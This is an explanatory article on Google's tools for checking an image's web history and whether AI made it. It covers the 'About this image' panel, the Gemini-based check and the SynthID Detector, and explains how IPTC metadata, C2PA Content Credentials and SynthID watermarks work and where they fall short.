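# Google's "About this image": checking where a picture came from and whether AI made it

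## What is "About this image", and how has it changed since 2023?

"About this image" is a panel in Google Search that shows roughly when Google first found a picture on the web, which other pages use it, and any data in the file about how the picture was made. Google announced the panel in May 2023 and launched it that October. It later connected the panel to SynthID, an invisible watermark that some AI tools place in the images they generate, and to C2PA Content Credentials, a signed record of how a file was made and edited. Google also offers two other checks for AI images, which use some of the same signals and are easy to mistake for the panel.

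People who see a striking picture in a feed, or get it from a friend, may not know whether to believe it. The picture may be a fabrication, a real photograph that somebody altered, or an out-of-context image, which is a real, unaltered photograph presented as showing a different event, place or time. A test for AI is useless for an out-of-context image because nothing in the photograph is false, but it helps to learn that the picture was already on the web years before the event it supposedly shows.

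Provenance is the history of a file: who or what made it, when, and how anyone changed it. Metadata is data stored in or with an image file, such as the creator's name, a credit line or the method of creation. A watermark, as used here, is a signal that a tool hides in the picture's pixels. A reverse image search takes a picture as its query and returns pages with the same or similar pictures. Google has offered reverse image search since 2011 under the name Search by Image, according to *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation* (Kellett, 2026). Much of "About this image" is such a search with dates and context added.

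### The promise of May 2023 and the launch of October 2023

Dunton (2023), in *Get helpful context with About this image*, announced the panel on 10 May 2023 to help people when a picture "doesn't feel quite right". Dunton, a product manager for Google Search, cited a 2022 study by Poynter, a journalism institute, in which 62% of people believed they came across misinformation every day or every week. The panel would arrive "in the coming months", first in the United States and in English. It would show when Google first indexed the image and similar ones (added them to the catalogue it searches), where the image may have first appeared, and where else it had appeared, such as on news, social media or fact-checking sites. In Dunton's example, a picture of a staged moon landing, the panel would lead the user to news articles that had identified the picture as AI-generated, so the evidence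 came from journalists and Google did not have to analyse the picture.

In the same post, Dunton also promised that Google would put markup, a machine-readable note, into the original file of every image its own AI tools generated. Other creators and publishers could add similar notes, and Google Search would then label their images as AI-generated. Dunton expected Midjourney, which runs an image generator, and Shutterstock, which sells stock pictures, to take part within months. Images would get a label only if their makers declared them as AI-generated.

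*3 new ways to check images and sources online* (Hebbar and Savčak, 2023) announced the panel's launch on 25 October 2023. It was available to English-language users worldwide, a much wider release than the US start Dunton had described. The contents were close to the May list, with two differences. Instead of "where it may have first appeared", the panel would show when Google may have first seen the image or similar ones, and whether other pages had published it much earlier. This was a more modest claim, since an earlier copy may exist that Google never found. The panel also now included metadata, with fields that may indicate that AI generated or enhanced the image.

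Hebbar and Savčak also used a new example, a photograph of a warped, sagging building in Sopot, Poland, that looks digitally altered but shows a real house. A user who opened the panel would find pages describing the building. Users could therefore confirm that a suspicious-looking picture was genuine, as well as identify a false one.

"About this image" launched with fewer ways to open it than Google had promised. Dunton had described four: the three dots beside a picture in Google Images, a search with Google Lens (Google's tool for searching with a photo or screenshot), a swipe up in the Google app and, "later this year", a right-click or long press on any image in Chrome. At launch, people could open it only from the three dots or from a link in "About this result", a companion feature that describes the website behind a search result. Google added it to Lens nine months later.

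The Chrome right-click option is harder to trace. Google did not mention it in its launch post or in its two main 2024 posts about the panel, and its help page, *Learn more about an image*, did not list it among the ways to reach the panel in March 2026. In May 2026 Techlicious reported a right-click option in desktop Chrome, but for a newer check that looks only for signs of AI. This check does less than the panel Dunton had promised would open with a right-click, and it would not help with an old photograph that has a false caption.

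### What Google added in 2024

On 31 July 2024, Google added the panel to Lens and to Circle to Search, a gesture on Android phones for searching anything on the screen. *New ways to access About this image* (Hebbar, 2024) gives the example of a friend who texts a picture of a cloud that looks like a UFO. The recipient presses and holds the home button or navigation bar, circles the picture, swipes up through the search results and taps the "About this image" tab. The recipient can also check a screenshot or saved copy in Lens. The panel then leads to sources explaining that the picture shows a rare but natural cloud formation over Dublin.

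This was probably the most useful change to the panel since its launch. Until then, users could open the panel only if they found the picture in Google's own results or on a page that Google described, but doubtful pictures mostly turn up elsewhere, in chats or social media feeds. Circle to Search was at first available only on select Android devices, including the latest Samsung and Pixel phones, while Lens worked in the Google app on both Android and iPhones. Hebbar also put the number of languages at 40.

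The same update let "About this image" identify an AI-generated picture if it contained a SynthID watermark. This watermark is in the pixels, so it is harder to lose by accident than metadata, the older signal. Hebbar warned that the person who posts an image can add or remove its metadata.

Early in 2024, Google joined the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry body behind Content Credentials. On 17 September 2024, Richardson (2024) announced in *How we’re increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* that the panel would use Content Credentials to show whether someone had created or edited an image with AI tools. According to the Google documentation quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New* (2024), support began on 13 November for images from apps, devices and services that met Google's conditions on version and signature.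 Content Credentials can also record that a picture came from a camera, whereas a SynthID watermark is evidence only of AI use.

### Two other checks, and a website that Google was said to have dropped

After 2024, Google put most of its effort into tools other than "About this image". On 20 November 2025, it began letting people upload an image to its Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI had generated or edited it, according to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. This Gemini-based check looks for SynthID, and Google soon extended it to video and audio.

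On 19 May 2026 the check reached Search. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* reported that people had used the check 50 million times in the Gemini app. It also announced that they could now run it in Lens, Circle to Search and AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, by typing "Is this made with AI?" Chrome was to get the check later. Weatherbed's *Google is trying to make deepfake detection more accessible for everyone* described the Chrome version, in which the user selects or circles an image on the page and then asks Gemini about it in a side panel. In Search and Chrome the check covered only images at first.

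As a result, Lens and Circle to Search now offer two separate features. A user who circles a picture can open the "About this image" tab to see the picture's history, or ask whether AI made it. Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings AI Content Verification To Search* treated the new AI check as an addition to the tab, which seems right, but the check is easy to mistake for an updated version of the tab because both start with the same gesture.

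The third check, the SynthID Detector, has a more confusing history. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) introduced it on 20 May 2025 as a website for finding SynthID watermarks, open to early testers. Access was still narrow in April 2026, when Google, in its *SynthID Detector onboarding form*, asked applicants to be active journalists or verification professionals and to apply from a work email address. In May 2026, Weatherbed reported that Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president at Google DeepMind, had told The Verge that Google had scrapped its plans to launch a dedicated verification portal. Weatherbed concluded that people would have to use Gemini to identify images from Google's own models, and expected this to displease those who avoid generative AI.

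Less than five months later, Google opened the website to everyone. Kohli (2026) announced the change in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, dated 7 October 2026. Google has not publicly explained why it changed course, and the May report is now out of date on who can use the website. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, dates the opening to 6 October, but Google's own date is the better one to use.

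The public Detector accepts images, video and audio, and is available worldwide in English. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) lists the companies whose watermarks the tool finds: Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean firm Kakao, with Apple to come "soon". Users must sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account, and a Google representative confirmed that there is no other way to get access (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Rijo adds that Google bars bulk checking by software and keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours.

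### How the three checks differ

The checks differ mainly in which signals they read. Google's help page for the Gemini app, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, is the clearest source for the middle column below. It describes the situation as of August 2026.

| | About this image | Gemini-based check | SynthID Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to find it | Google Images, "About this page", Lens in the Google app, Circle to Search | Gemini app, Lens, AI Mode, Circle to Search, Gemini in Chrome | synthid.com |
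| History on the web | Yes | Not part of the app's AI verification | No |
| SynthID | Yes | Watermarks from Google's AI tools only | Watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao |
| Content Credentials | Yes, since November 2024 | Yes in Gemini on the web and on Android; promised for Search and Chrome | No |
| Types of file | Images | Images; the Gemini app also takes video and audio | Images, video and audio |
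| Account | None mentioned in Google's instructions | Required in the Gemini app | Required |

If a picture made with ChatGPT carries OpenAI's SynthID watermark, the Detector can find the watermark. As of August 2026, Gemini could not, even though both services belong to Google and the watermark uses Google's technology. Gemini might still identify the picture if its Content Credentials were intact. It is unclear whether "About this image" recognises watermarks from companies other than Google, because Google does not address this in its instructions for the panel.

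The reverse case is a photograph from a phone that attaches Content Credentials when it takes the picture. The panel and the Gemini app can both show those credentials if they survive, but the Detector has nothing to find. For an old news photograph with a false caption, the panel is the only one of the three tools built to show where the picture appeared earlier on the web. Google advises Gemini users to run a reverse image search as a separate step.

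The Gemini app also limits users to about ten image checks in any 24 hours, which is plenty for casual use but very few for a newsroom.

### Is the panel still available?

"About this image" was still available in the spring of 2026. In March, Google's help page described it as a current feature that people could open from the image viewer in Google Search, "About this page", Lens or Circle to Search. The Lens route works only in the Google app on Android and iPhones. In May, Search Engine Journal also described the panel as something searchers could already use. Google does not appear to have announced the feature's withdrawal since then.

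Hebbar wrote in 2024 that the panel was available in 40 languages "globally", but Google states on its help page that the feature is "currently only available in some regions" and does not list the regions there. A reader who cannot find the tab may be in a region where it is unavailable.

The panel has also become less prominent in what Google publishes. In July 2026 Kellett, a senior engineering director for Search, marked 25 years of Google Images with a list of visual search milestones that included Lens, Circle to Search and AI Mode but not "About this image". An anniversary post is weak evidence, but the omission is consistent with Google's announcements of May and October 2026, which were about asking Gemini and about the Detector.

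Google said in May 2026 that people would be able "in the coming months" to check Content Credentials by asking a question in Search. In September, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) reported that the Android messaging app could now display them. Google seems not to have announced the same for Search by early December. In November, Google DeepMind's product page, *Google SynthID*, described the check in Gemini, Search and Chrome as a check for SynthID and did not mention Content Credentials. For now, people can see an image's Content Credentials without leaving Search by opening "About this image", which has supported them for two years.

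## What can an image's history on the web tell you?

An image's history on the web can show that the image is older than the event its caption describes, and it can lead to pages that explain what the image shows. It is much less useful for an image that appeared this morning, because Google may not have found other copies and people may not have written about it yet.

Google divides the history into a first-seen date, a list of pages and a section called "Early uses". The first-seen date is roughly when Google first found the image, or a visually similar one, on the web. The list contains pages that use the image or similar images. Google orders it by several factors, including visual similarity and "page helpfulness", to favour pages that help the user understand the picture's context. Google doesn't explain on its help page how it measures helpfulness. "Early uses" appears only for some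 images and contains pages much older than the other results, which may lead the user to whoever made or first uploaded the picture.

### What the first-seen date can prove

*"Image, Tell me your story!"* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024) describes a photograph with a false caption, which said it showed an Indian plane evacuating people from Kabul in 2021. Fact-checkers established that the photograph was taken in 2013 on a US plane in the Philippines. If Google had found a copy before 2021, the first-seen date would be enough to reject the caption, even for a user who didn't know where the photograph came from.

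A picture must exist before Google can find it on the web, so the first-seen date is the latest date on which somebody could have made it. If that date is earlier than the event in the caption, the picture cannot show the event. A later date is consistent with the caption but does not confirm it, because the picture may have existed for years before Google found it. A 1960s print scanned and posted today would get a recent date, as would an old photograph that had previously circulated only in private chats.

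An early date does not prove that a picture is real either. *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is about a video that people shared with false claims about Ukrainian military losses. The video was AI-generated and had been circulating since 2025. The panel does not accept videos, but a still picture can have the same history. As AI images get older, more of them will have first-seen dates from years ago.

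### Why a "similar" image can mislead

The first-seen date may belong to a different picture, because Google's wording covers "visually similar images" and the help page does not specify how close the match must be. For example, a new photograph of a famous bridge may look much like thousands of older ones. If Google matched it with one of those, the panel could show a date from long before the new photograph existed, and the user might reject a truthful caption.

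Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *EviScene* that web material about the same person or place as a picture may concern a different event or year. Their AI agent, which checks pictures against evidence from the web, therefore reads the source pages or compares the pictures on them with the one it is checking before it treats what it finds as evidence. A person using the panel can do the same by opening the oldest page and comparing details such as the weather, the clothes or the position of people in the crowd.

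Edited photographs cause a related problem. *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of fact-checked misinformation, includes a picture of a flooded subway to which somebody had digitally added a shark. If Google matched the edited picture with the original photograph, the panel could show the original's date, making the fake seem older than it was. The match would still be useful, because the user could open the earlier page and see the subway without the shark.

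### Pictures that only other pages can explain

The date hardly matters for the crooked house in Sopot, which Hebbar and Savčak used as their example at the panel's launch. The question is whether the building exists, and a digitally warped picture of an ordinary house could be just as old as a real photograph. The other pages answer that question because they describe the house. Pages with their own photographs of the building are better evidence than pages that repeat the same picture, since many sites can copy a single fake.

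Other pages can also correct a caption that is wrong about something besides when the picture was taken. In another example from Dufour and colleagues, people shared a picture of the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore as the "Tower One Hotel" in Nakuru, Kenya. A page that named the resort would have revealed the mistake, but the picture's age would not have.

New pictures are the hardest to check by their history. Suppose two pictures of an explosion appear within the same hour, one a photograph and the other made with AI. Neither has an earlier copy, and no page explains either one, so you can't use their histories to tell which is the photograph.

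In Dunton's example of the staged moon landing, the image's history would show that it was fake only after news articles had identified it as AI-generated. If few people notice a picture, such an article may never appear. Until somebody investigates, the user has to rely on other evidence, such as an AI label or watermark if the image has one.

### How common are out-of-context images?

The panel's history sections help most with real pictures that have false captions, so their value depends partly on how common such pictures are. AMMEBA is a useful source on this, although its data are now three years old. Google researchers led the survey, with co-authors from Full Fact and other fact-checking organisations. Its 83 raters reviewed 135,838 English-language fact checks, finishing in November 2023. They assumed each fact check was correct and recorded whether the false claim depended on an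 image, a video or audio. For images, they also recorded how the picture misled people, if they could still open the original post or an archived copy.

Pictures with a false context were the most common type throughout the period for which Dufour and colleagues had enough data. Pictures that carried a false claim as text came next, and altered or generated pictures were the least common. Within that last group, AI-generated images were very rare until about the start of 2023, but by the end of that year they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits. Part of the rise came from fact-checkers' interest in AI images, as they published unusually many articles about each one in early 2023.

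The survey also shows why AI images are a problem for reverse image search. A fact-checker can often find the original of an edited photograph and show what was changed, but a wholly generated picture has no original. Fact checks of altered or generated pictures included an unaltered original less often in 2023, and Dufour and colleagues suggest this may be partly because of the growth of AI images. A search can still turn up earlier copies of the fake or articles about it, and a photograph edited with AI still has an original.

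More recent figures show that AI fakes have become much more common. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports a rough count in which the charity suspected AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that by October 2026, AI-generated false content was "nearly a quarter" of everything the charity fact-checked. The Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa found a similar rise in a survey of 1,294 fact checks in at least ten languages. Agência Brasil (2026) reported that 81.2% of the cases involving AI dated from January 2024 to March 2026. This percentage shows when the AI cases appeared, not AI's share of all false content.

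Full Fact's "nearly a quarter" is a share of everything that one British organisation checks, including claims made only in words, so the share among false pictures could well be higher. According to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026), Full Fact warned in its 2026 report that misleading use of genuine information was still more common than outright fabrication. But "genuine information" could include statistics and quotations as well as photographs, so it is uncertain whether out-of-context images still outnumber AI images as they did in 2023. They probably remain common enough for an image's history to be worth checking.

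### How often does image search find the answer?

There seems to be no published test of how well the panel finds an image's history, but researchers have tested Google's reverse image search, which does a similar job.

Tonglet and colleagues collected 1,676 pictures that fact-checkers in India, Kenya and South Sudan had investigated, and ran some of them through a Google image search service for software developers. The search returned readable pages with a full or partial match for 66.2% of the pictures known to have appeared online before. A person might do better, because the researchers excluded other organisations' fact checks and their software could not usually read social media posts. Still, the search found nothing usable for about a third of the pictures that did have a history, so an empty result is weak evidence that a picture is new.

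Video is harder to trace, and Dufour and colleagues found that more than 60% of recent fact-checked claims with media involved it. To check a clip, a user has to search with a screenshot. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 222 videos that they had manipulated by editing real footage or adding AI-generated material. They ran 16 frames from each video through Google Lens and kept the top ten results for each frame. Lens found the source of only 26% of the videos, although this method could produce up to 160 links for each one. The best AI system that ran repeated text searches, changing its query as it learned more, found 60% while looking at no more than six candidate videos. The study tested Lens on video frames, so the 26% doesn't estimate how often "About this image" succeeds, but the results suggest that describing the scene in a text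 search is worth trying when a screenshot leads nowhere.

The pages that an image search finds may repeat the false claim. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification to Amplification*, measured how often this happens. They took 95 misleading images from 11 fact-checking websites in August and September 2024 and searched for each one on seven days, starting the day after the fact check appeared. They used computers in three parts of the United States, logged out of Google accounts. Three of the researchers then classified the pages behind 34,486 top results. Google's "Visual Matches" page showed pictures that look alike, and its "Exact Matches" page showed identical or nearly identical ones.

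| Type of result | Visual Matches | Exact Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Refutes the false claim | 7.7% | 27.7% |
| Repeats the false claim | 10.9% | 37.2% |
| Irrelevant | 78.9% | 32.1% |

The remaining results were relevant but neither repeated nor refuted the claim. Exact matches were more useful, but they contained more repetitions of the claim than corrections. The order of the results helped only a little. The first result on the exact-match pages refuted the claim in 41.7% of cases and repeated it in 37.1%, but from second place down, repetitions were more common. A user who sees the same caption on five pages may take this as confirmation even if all five copied the same mistake.

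Lin and colleagues also gave each page of results a score, which rose when corrections appeared near the top and fell when repetitions did. Average scores were positive for AI-generated images (3.25 for visual matches and 2.17 for exact matches) and negative for out-of-context images (−0.76 and −1.78). After the researchers allowed for the topic and timing of the search, the gap between the two types of image was statistically significant only for visual matches. One explanation they offer is that fact-checkers watch AI fakes closely, so there are more corrections to find.

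The researchers' definitions partly explain why this seems to contradict the idea that an image's history is most useful for out-of-context images. They counted a page as relevant only if it contained the picture and discussed the same issue as the fact check. A 2013 page about an evacuation in the Philippines would therefore be irrelevant to a false claim about Kabul, even though its date and caption would show that the claim was false. The study measured how often a search returns a correction, which probably understates how often the results contain a clue that an attentive user could follow. "Early uses" is designed to make such clues more prominent.

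Results also varied modestly with the timing of the search. They improved after a fact check appeared, were best around seven to ten days later and then got slightly worse. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor early results to a "data void", a period when few reliable pages about a claim exist. Every picture in the study already had at least one fact check when the searches began, but in the first hours after a picture appears, when people are most likely to share it, there may be no correction to find.

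The panel might do better than these results, since Google says it considers a page's helpfulness as well as visual similarity. That could matter because Pearce et al. (2026, *From authority to similarity*), who compared search results about climate change and biodiversity loss in six countries, found fewer authoritative sources in Google Images than in ordinary Google Search. They attribute this to a shift from ranking pages by their links to ranking pictures by similarity. Without a test of the panel, it is hard to know how far considering helpfulness makes up for this.

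### AI summaries in Google Lens

A user who searches for a picture in Lens may see an AI Overview, a summary written by Google's AI, above the other results. The overview is separate from "About this image", but it can appear in the same search and is quicker to read than a list of pages.

Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes the charity's searches using screenshots from misleading videos it had already fact-checked. For at least ten clips, the AI summaries either failed to identify the footage as inauthentic or contained false claims about it. In four cases they repeated the false claim from social media. One summary placed a crowd on Dover Beach in England, when the footage appeared to show a beach in Goa, India. Another identified a plane leaving Heathrow in May 2024 as the Air India aircraft that crashed in June 2025. Summaries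 also changed when Full Fact repeated the same search.

Full Fact did not report how many clips it tried in total, so its findings do not give an error rate. Google may also have improved the summaries since August 2025. Full Fact disclosed that it has received funding from Google.

Google told Full Fact that it could reproduce some of the errors, but blamed them on the visual search results. It said the search had found web pages and social media posts that combined a matching picture with false information, and the AI had used these to write its summary. If so, someone who skips the summary and reads the results may see the same false captions, but can at least check who published each one and when, and look for an older page that describes the picture differently.

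## How does Google learn that an image was made or edited with AI?

"About this image" can show that AI made or edited a picture, even one with no useful history, but only if the person or tool responsible left a sign of this in the file. Google looks for three signs: an unsigned metadata field called the IPTC Digital Source Type, C2PA Content Credentials and the SynthID watermark. As far as Google's documentation shows, Google does not try to detect AI from how a picture looks.

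Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) defend this approach in *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's paper on its image watermark. They argue that software which judges whether a picture looks AI-generated is generally less reliable, and that even a correct judgement usually leaves the picture's exact origin unknown. The drawback is that Google learns nothing about pictures from tools that leave no sign. The Gemini app is a partial exception. When Google launched the app's check in 2025, it said Gemini would look for SynthID and also "use its own reasoning", so its answer may include a guess.

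### The IPTC field

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) sets metadata standards for press photographs. Its Digital Source Type field records how somebody produced a picture. An AI image generator can fill in the field automatically, and a photographer, picture agency or website can do it with ordinary metadata software. Google reads the field from the image file. In its documentation for website owners, Google lists four codes that it supports:

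| Code | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model derived from existing content created the image | A picture from an AI image generator |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | The image combines such AI material with something else | A photograph in which AI replaced part of the scene or extended its edges |
| compositeSynthetic | The image is a mixture with at least one synthetic element | A photograph with a computer-generated object added |
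| algorithmicMedia | An algorithm created the image without any training data | A pattern drawn from a mathematical formula |

Not every code indicates generative AI. The algorithmicMedia code excludes it, and the synthetic element in a compositeSynthetic picture could come from ordinary computer graphics. None of the four codes describes an ordinary photograph, so the field can be used to label a picture as artificial but not to confirm that it came from a camera.

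The field is not signed, so Google cannot tell who filled it in or whether somebody changed it later. This weakness underlies Hebbar's warning that people can add or remove metadata when they post an image.

Routine work on a website can also remove the field. Google tells website owners that removing metadata makes image files smaller and pages faster to load. It asks them to keep at least the rights information, such as the creator, credit line and copyright notice, but does not include Digital Source Type in that minimum. A site could therefore follow Google's advice and still delete the only declaration that a picture was AI-generated. If the field is missing, a reader can infer only that this copy of the file has no declaration.

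It is unclear what became of the label that Google promised in 2023. IPTC (2023) reported that Google recommended the field to everyone who made AI images, but cautioned that they might not see an "AI-generated" label in Google Images "right away". Google's documentation now explains the four codes but doesn't mention such a label, or Midjourney and Shutterstock, the companies Dunton had expected to take part. Google's help for Search users lists "Digital Source" among the details an image may have, next to credit and copyright. The declaration seems to have become a detail that users must look for, instead of the label Dunton described.

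### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are meant to address the field's lack of a signature. A camera, editing program or AI generator that follows the C2PA standard produces a record in several steps.

The tool first records statements about the file, such as "an AI model generated this image" or "a camera captured this image", and usually the time. It then calculates a short digital fingerprint of the image data and packs it with the statements into a bundle called a manifest. The fingerprint ties the statements to that file, so nobody can simply move them to another picture. Finally, the tool signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. If somebody later changes the statements or a protected part of the picture, the signature or fingerprint no longer matches, and checking software can detect the change. A program that edits the picture can add its own signed statements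 to the record.

A matching signature proves only that the signer had a particular key. To find out whose key it was, the checking software looks at a certificate, a digital document that links the key to a camera maker, software company or other signer. Certification authorities issue these certificates, much as they do for secure websites, and C2PA keeps a Trust List of the authorities it accepts. As Richardson explained, the list helps confirm that a picture was taken with the specific camera model recorded in its data.

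Google sets two conditions for the signer before it may show Content Credentials in "About this image":

- The app, device or service must have adopted version 2.1 of C2PA or a later one.
- The certificate must come from an authority on the C2PA Trust List.

Google helped write version 2.1, which has stricter rules for validating a file's history. The panel may therefore show nothing for a picture from an older camera, even if another program can display the picture's credentials.

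AI companies and camera makers attach these records. Google began adding them to images from its Nano Banana Pro model in November 2025, in the Gemini app and two of its business services. OpenAI started earlier, with its DALL·E 3 model. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone attaches them to photographs.

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators and their risks, points out that valid credentials can document how a file was produced but cannot verify that the event in it took place. A photograph of a staged accident could have valid credentials from a real camera.

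Missing credentials are very weak evidence of how an image was made or edited. The tool used may not support C2PA, the signer may not meet Google's conditions, or the record may have been lost when somebody converted the file, took a screenshot or uploaded it to a platform that re-encodes pictures.

### Objections to C2PA

The most detailed criticism of C2PA is *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026). The group, mostly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describes the paper as the first comprehensive, independent security analysis of C2PA. They consider C2PA a promising idea, but think people should not yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

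The most important objection for "About this image" concerns certificates that their issuers have revoked, or cancelled. Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool reported the revocation. C2PA had certified both as conforming to its standard, which makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy. The standard also forbids using downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which Golaszewski and colleagues believe would protect privacy better.

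A second weakness is that the standard lets a signer leave part of a file unprotected. The Pixel 10 Pro did this with the location so that people could remove it later for privacy. The researchers changed the location in a Pixel photograph, and a tool that follows the standard displayed the false location without detecting the change. They also found that someone could replace the trusted timestamp, the outside evidence of when a file was signed, because the signed data does not refer to it.

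Records can also fail validation as they age. An image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues blame such failures partly on expired certificates. They add that C2PA certifies products based largely on companies' own reports, without examining the source code.

Only some of these problems affect the question of AI use. A false location or timestamp can mislead people about an event, but it does not change the statement about AI. The Nikon case is more serious, because a forged camera record could make an AI image look like a photograph. A forger has much less reason to fake a record of AI use, so "made with AI" is probably safer to believe than a record that a camera took the image. It is hard to know whether the panel would have accepted the Nikon file, because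 the published examples involve other companies' checking tools and Google does not say in its documentation whether it checks for revoked certificates.

According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, released in January 2026, incorporated some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their concerns. They also acknowledge that some promoters promise more than the standard's two stated goals, which are only that checking software can detect tampering with the credentials and with certain parts of the file. They judged the standard against three further goals that they consider essential, but they conclude that it fails to meet its own two as well.

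### How SynthID works

SynthID puts a watermark in the pixels of a picture, so it doesn't depend on data attached to the file. After an AI model generates a picture, a separate neural network called the encoder changes the pixels very slightly, in a way it learned during training. Another network, the decoder, can later examine any picture and calculate a score for the presence of the watermark. If the score is above a set threshold, the software reports a watermark. The decoder needs only the picture it is checking, not the unmarked original or the prompt that produced it.

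Gowal and colleagues describe the training as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, the encoder *f* and the decoder *g* should make the average of this sum as small as possible:

ℓ(g(t(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(t(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here *x* is a picture and *t* is a random everyday change, such as cropping or compression. The decoder should output +1 for a picture with a watermark and −1 for one without. ℓ is the penalty for a wrong output, so the sum grows if the decoder misses a watermark or detects one that isn't there. The condition on the right keeps the watermark invisible. In it, *d* measures how different the picture looks after marking, and ε is the largest difference allowed.

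A stronger watermark is easier to find after somebody edits the picture, but it is also easier to see. To test visibility, members of the DeepMind team looked at pairs of pictures, one with a watermark and one without, and tried to pick out the marked one. They aimed for a success rate within ten percentage points of the 50% that guessing would give. Outside raters looked for visual flaws in single pictures. The team considered the watermark invisible if the rates of flaws in marked and unmarked pictures did not differ significantly.

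Black-and-white photographs, flat logos, pixel art and sparse drawings are difficult to watermark because they have little room for a hidden signal. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), Google leaves some nearly uniform images and flat-coloured logos unmarked because a watermark would be visible. When Google Photos began marking pictures edited with its Reimagine tool, Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) warned that small edits, such as changing the colour of one small flower in the background, might also be too slight to mark.

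The watermark can also contain a hidden message, called the payload, which helps distinguish the models or customers that use SynthID. The version for outside partners stores 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. DeepMind trained the system to detect the watermark and to read the payload as separate tasks, so the decoder may find a watermark even if the payload is too damaged to read. Google may use payloads to tell its own images from its partners', although it has not explained this publicly.

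The watermark can survive many edits that would remove metadata because training includes everyday changes to images. DeepMind tested it against 30 types of change, including compression, rotation, noise and combinations of edits. People can still deliberately remove or forge provenance signals, and Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible.

If a check finds no watermark, the picture may still be AI-generated. Its maker may not use SynthID or may have adopted it only after the picture was made, or heavy editing may have damaged the watermark. Google gives a similar warning in the SynthID Detector's instructions, which Rijo quotes: "This is not a general AI detector."

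### Which companies' watermarks can Google find?

The SynthID Detector detects watermarks from four companies (Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao), but in November 2026 Google DeepMind still described the checks in Gemini, Search and Chrome as a way to find content from Google AI. Google has not said which companies' watermarks "About this image" recognises.

Google puts the watermark on its own AI-generated images, with exceptions such as flat-coloured logos. By May 2026, it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos. OpenAI marks images from ChatGPT and its service for software developers, except those from a few models it plans to retire soon, including gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5.

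Apple is the newest company to adopt SynthID. *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images* (Chawake, 2026) reported in October that Apple would mark pictures from its Image Playground app and some AI-edited photographs. *肉眼不可见* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report on an Apple support document of 5 November, lists the other tools: Image Wand, which makes pictures from sketches, and the Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing functions in Photos. A real photograph gets the watermark if someone edits it with one of these Photos functions, so a holiday picture may test positive because its owner removed a stranger from the background.

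Apple's document refers people to the SynthID Detector to check for the watermark. But in mid-November, Google DeepMind's product page still listed Apple as coming "soon," so it is unclear whether the Detector can find Apple's watermarks yet.

IT之家 also reports that the iPhone 18 Pro's "Apple Reference Image" feature uses the SynthID standard to mark the pixels of real photographs, so that people can prove they are genuine. If that is right, Google and Apple will have to make clear whether a detected mark means that an image came from AI or from a camera.

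Many popular image generators are not on the Detector's list. Wu and colleagues' review covers models from Midjourney, xAI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Black Forest Labs, none of which is among the four companies. People can download some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, and run them on their own computers, where no company's online service can mark the finished picture. Google may still recognise an image from these tools if it has metadata.

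### Example: a picture made with ChatGPT

Suppose someone uses ChatGPT to create a picture of a flooded street. OpenAI attaches Content Credentials to the file and puts a SynthID watermark in its pixels. One person posts the original file, another posts a copy without its metadata, and a third takes a screenshot.

| Version | Content Credentials | SynthID watermark | Google checks that could identify it |
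|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | Present | Present | About this image, Gemini and the SynthID Detector |
| Copy stripped of metadata | Gone | Present, if nobody changed the pixels | SynthID Detector |
| Screenshot | Gone | Likely to survive, but may be harder to detect | SynthID Detector |

"About this image" and Gemini can use the original file's Content Credentials if the file meets Google's conditions. OpenAI has said it made its credentials conform to C2PA so that other platforms could recognise them more easily. Once the credentials are gone, the image has no signal that Gemini is known to recognise, because the watermark is OpenAI's. "About this image" might find the watermark if it accepts other companies' marks.

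Platforms that strip the metadata often change the picture in other ways, such as shrinking or compressing it, which can weaken the watermark. OpenAI therefore recommends checking the original exported file where possible. Its checking page, openai.com/verify, looks for both OpenAI's credentials and its watermark.

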